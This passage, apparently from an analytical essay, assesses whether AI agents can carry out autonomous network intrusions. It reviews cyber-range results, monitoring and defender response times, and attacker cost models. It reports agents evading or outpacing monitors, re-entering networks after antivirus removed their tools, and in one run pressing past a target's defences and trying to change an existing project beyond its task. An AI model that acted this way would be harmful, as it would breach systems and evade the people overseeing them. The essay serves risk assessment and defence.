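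Some of the failures look more like bad judgement than ignorance. In one run, Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but it meant careful with its limited number of requests, and it kept trying to get around the target's defences. GPT-5.6 Sol solved another task harmlessly, but where an experienced intruder would have stopped, it kept testing, which led it to try to change an existing project.

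However, StealthBench is weak evidence about whether a security team would catch an agent. The runs were judged by three of the eight AI models under test, and no real defender took part. Some of the faults, such as drawing in uninvolved users, are breaches of professional conduct that might not set off any alarm. Dawson and Wood also gave the agents neutral instructions, while an attacker would presumably ask for stealth. Such a request might help less than expected, since they report that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when explicitly told not to.

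In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested several models on a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a way to do this by chaining five steps together, using less than £150 in tokens.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials and unexpected network traffic. This supports the sceptics where monitoring is good, but undermines their case at companies that rely on a basic system. AISI doesn't say whether the advanced system detected the five-step route, or whether anyone would have acted on its alerts.

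### Tests in which somebody fights back

Most tests of AI attackers have no active defender. According to the October update, Claude Opus 5 took full control of Booz Allen's test network in every attempt. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", and it scored the models partly from security logs and intrusion sensors, so evidence of each attack was available. But it doesn't describe anyone using that evidence to remove the model from the network.

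*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated networks, some of which had antivirus software, decoy machines and an AI agent playing a watchful administrator. When the antivirus removed an attacking agent's tool, the agent could often alter it and quickly get back in. But the attacking agents also kept setting off the decoys and leaving warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents were learning to adapt to defences but still found disciplined, stealthy work difficult. Their best system ran on GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

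In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), from the security company Alias Robotics and its partners, ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a military-style network, the attacker took all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. On an office-style network, the defender made the attacker three times slower and cut the number of machines it took by 45%. The defenders also strengthened the networks, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from detecting the attacker.

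A follow-up suggests that preparation mattered more. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked and the defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker broke into the office-style network in all ten contests there, taking between 2 and 12 machines. The other ten, on a military-style network with strong internal barriers, ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

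How soon the defender noticed the attacker hardly affected who won. In three of the ten office contests, the defender never noticed. The fastest detection came after 8 minutes, and the attacker still took every machine in that contest. On the military-style network, defenders often took longer than 8 minutes to notice the attacker but lost nothing, because internal barriers stopped it from spreading. Balassone and colleagues identified internal barriers and changing default passwords in advance as the most effective defences.

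The office defenders noticed the attacker in seven contests out of ten and lost them all, which is a problem for the simple version of the sceptics' argument. But those defenders were AI agents, and competent people might have done better with the same alerts. The attackers also weren't especially good at hiding, since most were detected through their scanning and password guessing.

Tests with human defenders are rare and small. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, published in September 2026, had five people do the same job as its automated defenders, three against one attack strategy and two against another. A more informative test would repeat the CISA exercise with a current AI agent instructed to avoid detection.

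### A race between two clocks

Intruders can also succeed by reaching their goal before defenders shut them out. If the first useful alert appears *A* minutes after entry and defenders need *R* more minutes to shut the intruder out, the intruder has less than *A* + *R* minutes to reach the goal. Stealth makes *A* longer and speed shortens the time to the goal, so an attacker can use one to make up for a lack of the other.

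Human criminals are already fast. The average time to move to a second machine is 29 minutes, but CrowdStrike (2026) puts the fastest case in 2025 at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Sophos puts the average time to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in most company networks, at 3 hours 24 minutes. CrowdStrike and Sophos both sell protection against such attacks.

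| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals reach another machine | 29 minutes on average | CrowdStrike |
| Criminals begin stealing data | Within 4 minutes in one case | SecurityBrief US |
| Intruders reach Active Directory | 3 hours 24 minutes on average | Sophos |
| AI agent takes over the office-style test network | 84 minutes in its fastest full takeover without detection | Balassone and colleagues |
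| Defenders disconnect infected machines | Within 20 minutes at one organisation, never at the other | CISA exercise |

After reaching another machine, an intruder still has to reach the goal, so defenders may have longer than 29 minutes to protect the company. The 84-minute takeover is closer to a full intrusion, but the intruder at the pump company would still have to find the right drawings.

If an alert had appeared 30 minutes into that takeover, the defenders would have had 54 minutes left. The faster team in the CISA exercise would have responded with time to spare, but a company whose analyst starts work at nine the next morning would have lost its network. So an agent no faster than a good human criminal could take over many companies' networks, and making it ten times faster would make little difference at companies that don't check alerts until morning.

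Speed could matter more against companies with a good team on duty all night, because an agent that finishes in ten minutes might beat a 20-minute response. But an agent that does hours of work in ten minutes may be easier to spot, since few administrators work that fast. Speed also helps little when an intruder needs to stay for months, because even a response that takes a week comes in time to stop them.

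Published averages may soon become harder to compare. CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, but the August 2026 edition added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). If later editions show faster attacks, some of the change may come from including automated ones.

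### Whether AI shortens the response

Defenders can use AI too, and they would most like it to speed up the slow work of reading alerts. Jacobs's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* describes an April 2026 test in which the security vendor Simbian had 11 models search realistic Windows logs for signs of an attack. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 46% of the evidence on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2%, often because they stopped early, treating the search as finished.

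A score of 46% is less bad than it sounds if defenders need only one good clue. If an intrusion leaves ten independent pieces of evidence, a system that finds each with 46% probability will find at least one 99.8% of the time. Real clues are less independent than that, and in practice the system's usefulness depends on how many false alarms come with them. The organisation that never reacted in the CISA exercise already had the real alerts, so a model that found more evidence would not have helped it, but one that reliably threw out the false alarms might have. Newer models may do better, and Simbian itself argues that models need supporting software and information about the organisation they are defending.

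Detecting an attack faster doesn't help if the response is poor. In the office-style test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a small specialised model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but then failed to change important passwords and locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number it took with no defender.

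An automated defender that disconnects a machine within seconds could stop an agent that no human team would catch in time, but it could also cut off a hospital's patient records because of a false alarm. Many companies will probably let AI isolate an ordinary laptop long before they let it isolate a critical server. An intruder who moves quickly from the laptop to the server would then only have to act faster than human defenders.

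Decoys avoid part of this problem. No employee has a reason to log in to a fake server, so an alert from one is much more likely to be real, and a security team can act on it without first sorting through thousands of others. Booz Allen Hamilton says that methods including deception cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that the company launched a product based on the idea at the same time. But the agents that Liu and colleagues tested did repeatedly interact with decoys.

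## Learning an unfamiliar network and finishing a long operation

An intruder who gets past the endpoint software on the purchasing laptop still doesn't know where the pump drawings are. A network scan lists the machines and the programs they run, but deciding what to do with that list takes knowledge of the company. Practitioners disagree about whether AI agents can acquire that knowledge.

### What a scan leaves out

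Some accounts give more access than their owners' job titles suggest. The pump company's quality manager might be able to open every engineering folder because she once covered for a colleague on leave and nobody removed the permission afterwards. An intruder who doesn't know this may spend a week trying to become an administrator, which is harder and more likely to be detected, when her password would be enough.

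An intruder also benefits from knowing how the company works with others. If its engineers send their drawings to an outside design firm every Friday, the design firm may be the easier place to steal them. In an exercise that CISA described in 2024, its authorised attackers found unsecured administrator passwords and took over an organisation's Windows network. They then found that the organisation had trust relationships with several outside partners, and used one to get into a partner's systems.

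The drawings may exist in five versions, and the one with the latest date may be an old revision that somebody accidentally resaved. A server that looks full of secrets but that no employee uses may be a decoy. The intruder must also decide when to stop looking, since opening each extra folder adds a little risk, but leaving too early may mean taking the wrong file.

### Unwritten knowledge and fast reading

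Sceptics point out that much of what an intruder needs to know about a network isn't written down. Employees know it from working there, and experienced intruders compensate with habits they formed in dozens of other networks, such as a sense of which machines are worth examining more closely. A model trained mostly on text has had little chance to learn those habits, so it will make more wrong moves, and in a monitored network somebody may notice them.

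Others reply that companies write down far more than people making this argument assume. Permission settings record who can open what, help-desk tickets record what broke and who fixed it, and old emails explain the abbreviations in server names. An agent can read thousands of pages of this material in an evening, while a person can only sample it. When AISI had several models examine a copy of its research platform, each found configuration mistakes worth fixing.

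CISA's more recent exercise, from August 2026, also suggests that written settings can be enough to lead an intruder to privileged systems. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the weaknesses were in configuration, passwords and permissions that a security team could check directly, and CISA identified no zero-day. The organisation whose staff reacted quickly forced the testers off their original route. But when the testers started again from access they were assumed to have, permissions and cloud settings still led them to privileged systems.

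An AI agent can learn much of what employees know about their company by reading its files quickly, but it is less clear that fast reading can replace a human intruder's judgement about what to read. The agent also needs an account that can open the right files, and a purchasing employee's account may raise an alert if it opens thousands of files in an evening.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

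AISI's 32-step range from April, The Last Ones, tests whether an agent can sustain an attack across a whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as four subnetworks with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network.

AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April, completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unsuccessful attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway, before stalling.

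AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If they were equally good and their nine combined successes fell at random among their attempts, the later version would get six or more about 18% of the time.

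The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the improvement is real. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure to finish showed little about its skill with industrial systems. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

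The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the cyber range The Last Ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that models may soon do too well on such ranges for the results to be informative, and calls for tests with active defenders.

Both AISI ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network. They had no defenders, defensive tools or penalty for triggering alerts, and AISI had placed weaknesses in sequence, so a route to the goal always existed. An intruder in a real network can't be sure a route exists and may spend days on one that leads nowhere.

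### How reliable each step has to be

If the 32 steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step to finish 60% of the time (0.984³² ≈ 0.6), and about 96.3% to finish 30% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

With a 98.4% chance of completing each step, an agent would finish a 100-step operation only about 20% of the time, but the 98.4% depends on how AISI chose to divide the attack. If AISI had split the same work into 64 smaller steps, a 60% chance of finishing the attack would require 99.2% per step, although the attack would be no harder.

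The calculation also ignores recovery from errors, which changes the result far more. Suppose that each try at a step works only 80% of the time, but the agent notices its failures and can try again:

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 77% |

AISI's results could therefore come from an agent that fails one attempt in five, as long as it is good at recognising a failure and doing something else.

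Steps also differ in difficulty. If Mythos Preview had faced the same 3.7% risk of failure at every step, its unsuccessful attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average, but they reached about 18. That would fit with a few hard steps late in the attack causing most of the failures, though seven attempts are too few to be sure. The open model GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could come from too little hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan, and that the step counts can't distinguish the two.

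Recovering from a failed try is riskier on a monitored network. The same agent, with an 80% chance of success per try and unlimited retries, will always finish eventually on an undefended range. If each failed try carries a 5% chance that somebody removes it from the network, it finishes all 32 steps 67% of the time. If that chance is 20%, it finishes 21% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a high score on an undefended range can't be assumed to hold at a monitored company.

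### A test with many dead ends

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, comes closer to testing whether an agent can choose where to look. Its first part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 of these are on a route the attacker can use, and the other 113 are there to waste the agent's time.

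Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model paired with a harness. In the standard test, each system received only the address of an application or the entry point to a network. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three runs. The other five solved between 5.7% and 15.0% of the network tasks. Results varied a lot between runs. If a task counts as solved when any of the three runs succeeded, the best system's network score rises to 43.9%.

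On the web applications, the agents' main obstacle was finding the flawed page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. Telling the agents which pages had flaws raised their success rate by up to 21.8 percentage points.

Several agents gained little from a map of the network, because they still had to work out which machines mattered and how to connect the steps. The best score rose to 46.3% when the prompt named specific flaws and gave other concrete hints, so even an agent given much of what reconnaissance would have revealed failed more often than not.

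The agents often spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. Liu and colleagues contrast this with experienced testers, who rank machines by the services they expose, the passwords they may hold and the other systems they might give access to. In one network, the agents broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords and other internal knowledge, so they missed the route to the next system. A specialised hacking agent failed the same task.

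This counts against the idea that fast reading will make up for missing experience. The wiki had the information and the agents could have read it quickly, but they didn't treat it as worth reading. But a developer could probably correct this particular habit with an instruction or some training, because someone who has seen the mistake can write down the lesson.

In some networks, the agents faced antivirus software or a simulated defender, and some machines restarted periodically to test whether an agent could keep its access. The agents repeatedly contacted honeypots, which suggests that they weren't good at telling bait from a real service.

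### Booz Allen's network and the effect of the harness

Booz Allen Hamilton's test of 18 models, published in August, produced higher scores for the best model. Each model controlled an attacking machine, started with either a stolen employee password or nothing, and tried to gain full administrative control of what Booz Allen calls a production-grade company network. Booz Allen tested each combination more than once and scored it from the network's own records, so agents got no credit for false claims of success.

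Claude Mythos took full control in every attempt that began with a password. It was also the only model to break in from outside without one and go on to take full control. Four of the 18 models reached full control in at least some conditions, and another four moved between machines but got no further. Two more obtained further passwords but didn't move between machines, and the remaining eight stopped earlier. About two-thirds of the models could reliably get in from outside without a password, so they differed mostly in how far they got after entry.

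Booz Allen ranked the models without giving them a special harness. In separate testing, it connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness and found that the pair "rivaled" Mythos. Sonnet 5, presumably the same model, had got no further than initial access in the main test. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, so it is hard to judge how closely it matched Mythos. Booz Allen also says that relatively simple supporting software got less capable models past the point where most had stalled, just short of full takeover.

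If the claim is right, many of the agents stalled because they lost track of a long task, not because they lacked hacking skill. A harness can store what an agent has learned, repeat the goal and return the agent to an earlier decision when an approach fails. But a harness may also contain its designers' expertise, such as a sensible order in which to examine machines. In that case, people would have supplied the experience that sceptics consider hard to learn, and every later attack could reuse it.

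### Why the same model can look strong and weak

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and solved 31.7% of the network tasks in AgentCyberRange. The two rates are similar, but AISI's counts only complete takeovers of one network, while AgentCyberRange's covers eight networks and includes progress in those that the agent never fully controlled.

The limits on each run also differed. AgentCyberRange stopped each agent after two hours or 500 steps, whereas AISI let agents use up to 100 million tokens and found that the best were still making progress when they reached the limit. Some of the failures in AgentCyberRange may therefore be unfinished attacks, which an undetected criminal would have no reason to stop after two hours.

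| Test | Obstacles | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | None | Completing all 32 steps | 6 of 10, later version of Mythos Preview |
| AgentCyberRange networks (Liu and colleagues) | Many dead ends, and in some networks antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender | Share of tasks solved | 31.7%, GPT-5.5 |
| Company network (Booz Allen Hamilton) | Described as defended, with logs and intrusion sensors | Furthest stage reached | Full control in every attempt with a password, Claude Mythos |
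| Zero Energy (AISI) | Stronger security controls and automated endpoint protection, but no security team | Recovering one administrator's credential | Every completed run, two OpenAI models |

How far GPT-5.6 Sol got depended heavily on the network. It nearly completed The Last Ones, got as far as moving between machines in Booz Allen's test, and failed every attempt on Zero Energy. A forecaster who had seen only the result on The Last Ones would have overestimated how well it would do on the hardened network.

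### A network without a planted route

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. Its fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate Windows domains. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The agents began with a connection to the network but no account, and Zorz reports that they received only the objective.

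GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have failed under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the institute's range to remain unbeaten for much longer. Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in 12 runs, but the model may not always succeed, since a true success rate of 78% would produce such a streak about once in 20 times.

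The agents' behaviour is more relevant to reconnaissance than their score is. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The router mistake helped the agents at the start, but their behaviour is still hard to reconcile with the view that agents can only follow a route somebody has prepared.

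Sceptics can still object that the network was unusually tidy. It was small, with no real users, cloud identity services or clutter from old systems, so it lacked the forgotten permissions, misleading file names and undocumented arrangements that make a real company hard for a stranger to understand. The goal also required little knowledge of the company, because an administrator's credential is valuable in any Windows network. But clutter can help an intruder too, who could use the quality manager's forgotten permission to gain access.

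AISI regards the results as support for OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, that level covers end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. One small network without a security team is fairly weak evidence for such a broad capability. The results also don't show how Anthropic's or Google's newest models would perform, because AISI has yet to report results for other developers on this range.

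Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra tasks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. It also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-stage operations that require an agent to adapt and recover from failures. This is a large improvement within one model generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium tasks, even though it had solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

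### Operations that outlast a test

The slower of the two models on Zero Energy typically needed less than two days. But an attacker who wants drawings that the engineers won't finish until March needs an agent that can keep track of an operation for months. The agent will have to work from notes that it or its harness made weeks earlier, some of which will be wrong by then. An early mistake, such as recording the wrong server as the location of the drawings, could mislead the agent every time it resumes work.

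One agent wouldn't have to do all of this in a single run. RAND observed one model using progress that another model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. An attacker could likewise use a series of short runs, with each agent starting from the access and notes the last one left. RAND warns that if defenders only partly clean up an intrusion, a later agent may find much of the work already done.

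The periodic restarts in AgentCyberRange are a small test of one part of this, since an agent that hadn't prepared a way back would lose access to the machine. But each attempt lasted at most two hours, and nobody at the simulated company reorganised the file server during that time. A test of case 4 would have to let the network change while the agent waited, and add the valuable file only after several weeks.

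## What attackers gain by removing the human operator

An agent that could wait in the pump company's network until March and then copy the right drawings could run an intrusion alone, but attackers might not choose to use it, because gangs and spy agencies already have people who do this work. Agents may be capable of running intrusions alone years before attackers prefer to let them, and forecasters rarely say which of these two dates they are predicting.

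### The cost of one success

A simple model shows what the attacker's choice depends on:

expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + chance of detection × loss when detected) ÷ chance of success

An attacker whose attempts succeed one time in ten needs ten attempts on average for each success. Each attempt uses labour or computing, and the attacker can lose more if defenders notice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent working alone costs $50 per attempt, succeeds 10% of the time and is detected 60% of the time. A human operator costs $2,000 per attempt, succeeds 40% of the time and is detected 30% of the time. A criminal who is detected loses $100, the price of new servers and accounts. A spy agency loses $1 million, because detection exposes a zero-day, secret equipment and access that took years to build.

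For each success with an AI agent, the criminal pays (50 + 0.6 × 100) ÷ 0.1, or $1,100. The agency pays (50 + 0.6 × 1,000,000) ÷ 0.1, or about $6 million.

| Who runs the intrusion | Criminal's cost per success | Spy agency's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $1,100 | $6,000,500 |
| Human operator | $5,075 | $755,000 |

On these figures, a human operator is cheaper than the AI agent once detection costs the attacker more than about $860. The criminal should therefore use the agent and the agency should keep its operator, even though the agent is equally good in both cases.

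Cheaper computing would hardly change the agency's decision. Even if the agent improved to match the human's success rate and was noticed no more often, the agency would save less than 1%. The agency has a reason to switch only if the agent does better than its staff.

The loss from detection also depends on whether the attacker can switch to another victim. A criminal hired to steal the pump drawings can't sell the client some other company's drawings, so he may lose the whole fee if he is detected. In a targeted intrusion, even a small-time criminal has some of the agency's reasons for caution.

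### Bowley's calculation, redone

In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview's first results on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, the blogger Rob Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would still be cheaper and more reliable than the model.

Bowley estimated that each success would cost $2,900 to $3,500 with Mythos Preview and $1,750 to $2,625 with a human expert. The Mythos Preview estimate was based on a run by the older Claude Opus 4.6 that cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed that it would also need more tokens for the harder steps near the end. That brought the cost to about $880 a run, with three or four runs per success. The human expert would need 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, and Bowley assumed that the expert would succeed the first time.

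Figures AISI published in July support the starting point but not the $880. By those figures, a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. Runs on this range were also limited to 100 million tokens, so a model at five times the price would cost about $425 a run if it used the same mix of tokens. At 3 successes in 10, each success would cost about $1,400, already less than the cost of Bowley's human expert. At AISI's newer estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800.

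Newer models have widened the gap. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that in 3 of 10 attempts, Kimi took over a small company network with antivirus on every machine. It succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts at a harder version, where it started outside the network without a password. Each successful run cost around $42.

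| Calculation | Cost of a run | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900–3,500 |
| Mythos Preview, at AISI's token limit | $425 | 3 of 10 | about $1,400 |
| Later Mythos Preview, same price | $425 | 6 of 10 | about $700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, starting inside | $42 | 3 of 10 | about $140 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, starting outside | $42 | 1 of 10 | about $420 |
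| Human expert, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | assumed certain | $2,500–3,800 |

The Kimi rows come from different networks than the others, and their totals count each failed run at the same cost as a successful one. If failed runs cost twice as much, the totals rise to about $240 and $800, still far below the cost of an expert.

A low price per run is of little use to an attacker if the model can't finish the job. AISI estimates that a run of DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones cost $1.19, but the model didn't get far enough to take over the network. On simpler tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Attackers therefore save the most on work that cheap models can already do reliably, and the range of such work is growing. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling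 faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

Bowley's conclusion is therefore out of date for undefended networks (case 2). None of these ranges had defenders who responded, so all the figures leave out the loss from detection, which was almost the entire cost for the spy agency in the invented example.

### Which phases get cheaper

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the skill and time needed for phases of an attack that used to take rare expertise or months of work. To identify these phases, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each of 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, without AI.

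On average, preparing the exploits and malicious programs took 36% of the resources. Reconnaissance took 19%, and carrying out the attack's final goal took 18%. The other four phases, including delivering the attack and maintaining communication with the compromised machines, each took 3% to 10%.

These shares limit how much an attacker can save by automating only some phases. If AI could prepare exploits and malicious programs for free, a $100,000 attack would still cost $64,000. If reconnaissance became free too, the attack would cost $45,000. To make such an attack a hundred times cheaper, AI would have to do nearly all of the work, including the parts inside the victim's network where agents are less reliable.

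The estimates come from exceptional attacks, several by governments, so they are a poor guide to an extortion gang's budget. Rodriguez and colleagues' test of an AI model is also dated. In that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges and did worst at exploiting flaws, succeeding about 6% of the time. Since then, some of AI's clearest progress has been in writing exploits, which is part of the phase the experts found most expensive.

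### Why most people escape targeted attacks

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) explains why billions of people with poor security rarely fall victim to a skilled attacker. He divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. Sending a fraudulent email to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million. But if an attack needs research or conversation with each victim, attacking twice as many people costs about twice as much.

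An attacker who puts work into each victim has to choose victims who will bring in more than the attack costs, and Herley argues that this is harder than it looks. Suppose, to put dollar figures on his example, that an attack costs $1,000 and a successful one brings in $20,000. At least one attack in 20 must then succeed for the attacker to break even. If only one potential victim in 10,000 is worth attacking, the attacker has to find outward signs that identify a group in which at least one in 20 is, a 500-fold increase.

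Few tests are that good. Herley points out that a mammogram, after decades of refinement, is positive about 14.5 times as often for people with cancer as for people without it. An attacker with a weaker test either loses money or has to ignore nearly everyone. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that because wealth is very concentrated, attackers who put work into each victim do best to ignore most people.

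If cheap agents cut the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $10, an attacker would need only one success in 2,000 attempts, and the signs would need to be only five times as common among worthwhile victims as among others. A test much less accurate than a mammogram would be good enough. People and small companies that have escaped attack because it cost too much to find out whether they were worth attacking would lose that protection.

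The saving depends on AI doing all the work for each victim, including reading what it steals. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested parts of that work in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argued that attackers have nearly always had to choose between reaching millions of victims with a generic attack and studying a few closely, and that language models could remove the need to choose.

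In one experiment, a model searched about half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. It found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A stronger model read each employee's mail as a whole and correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use.

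Carlini and colleagues also had a model examine 200 little-used browser extensions, which human attackers have little reason to study. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, but people had to check the model's reports.

In 2025, such attacks were often too expensive to be practical. Processing the Enron emails cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. The model that found the affair would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall, and AISI's figures suggest they were right.

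They also argued that unreliable models are less of a problem for criminals than for most businesses, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds only if the attacker can safely move on to the next victim after a failed attempt.

### One person and many agents

The hacker whose agents breached about 100 companies this autumn released them on 25 September to attack more than 1,200 websites. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $4 for each site they tried and $50 for each one they breached. About 92% of the attempts failed, which would be a very poor record for a human expert but matters little when each attempt costs about $4.

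Even if the victims had noticed every attempt, and each detection had cost the hacker $10 in replacement accounts and servers, a breach would have cost only about $170. But the $50 figure excludes the hacker's time and equipment, and Forlini doesn't say whether the hacker made any money.

Fortune describes hackers as "AI agent babysitters", and if they work that way, full autonomy benefits them less. If one operator watches 20 agents, labour in the invented example falls from $2,000 to $100 per attempt, so removing that last person saves the criminal only $100. If the agents succeed 10% of the time alone, a supervisor who raises that to about 19% covers their own pay, assuming defenders notice the agents just as often. For the spy agency, even an improvement to 10.1% would be worth the supervisor's pay.

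Falling prices could lead criminals to use agents heavily long before they stop supervising them. A supervisor is most likely to hold back an attacker who needs speed. If an agent has to wait 10 minutes for approval, a security team that disconnects machines within 20 minutes has a much better chance of stopping it. Supervision also limits an attacker who wants to run thousands of agents, because one person can't follow them all.

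### Getting paid

After an agent breaks into a company, the attacker still has to turn that access into money, which Herley argued is usually the hardest part of cybercrime. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concluded that a gang stealing bank passwords is limited mainly by how many mules it can recruit.

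Attackers earned surprisingly little from other kinds of access. Herley cites a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently brought its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could buy control of a thousand ordinary computers in rich countries for $100 to $180.

These prices are old, and extortion has since changed the business. When a company pays a ransom in cryptocurrency, its bank can't recall the money, so the gang doesn't need a mule to receive it. But the gang still has to persuade the victim to pay and turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money without being traced. A gang that can collect and launder only ten ransoms a month won't earn a hundred times more by using agents to break into a thousand companies.

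However, they would let it choose the ten victims most likely to pay well. The Enron experiments show that models can help with this by reading stolen files and finding what a victim would most want to keep secret. Using stolen data therefore depends less on people than sceptics sometimes assume. Laundering money still depends on people because it needs accomplices and accounts outside the victim's network.

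### Methods that already work

Established gangs have another reason to wait. In March 2025, Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* reported that hackers already had the AI tools to build adaptable malware but little reason to use them while phishing, scams and ransomware kept working. James White of the security company CalypsoAI said attackers were saving these capabilities for later. The incident response firm Mandiant had not yet seen an attack involving truly autonomous AI, and its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, said he wasn't worried about any of that "right now".

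Carmakal's observation now looks outdated, because Google, which owns Mandiant, has since described an operation that it considers fully automated. The argument about incentives, which Hutchins repeated in September 2026, is harder to dismiss. A gang that makes good money from rented tools and bought passwords takes a risk when it replaces them with agents that may behave unpredictably.

But that argument applies only to people who already have a working method. Someone who lacks the skill to run an intrusion has no operator to replace, so even an agent that fails nine times out of ten is an improvement. Newcomers may prefer autonomous intrusion well before established gangs do, and if they succeed cheaply, the gangs will have to compete with them for the same victims.

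### Why governments might keep their operators

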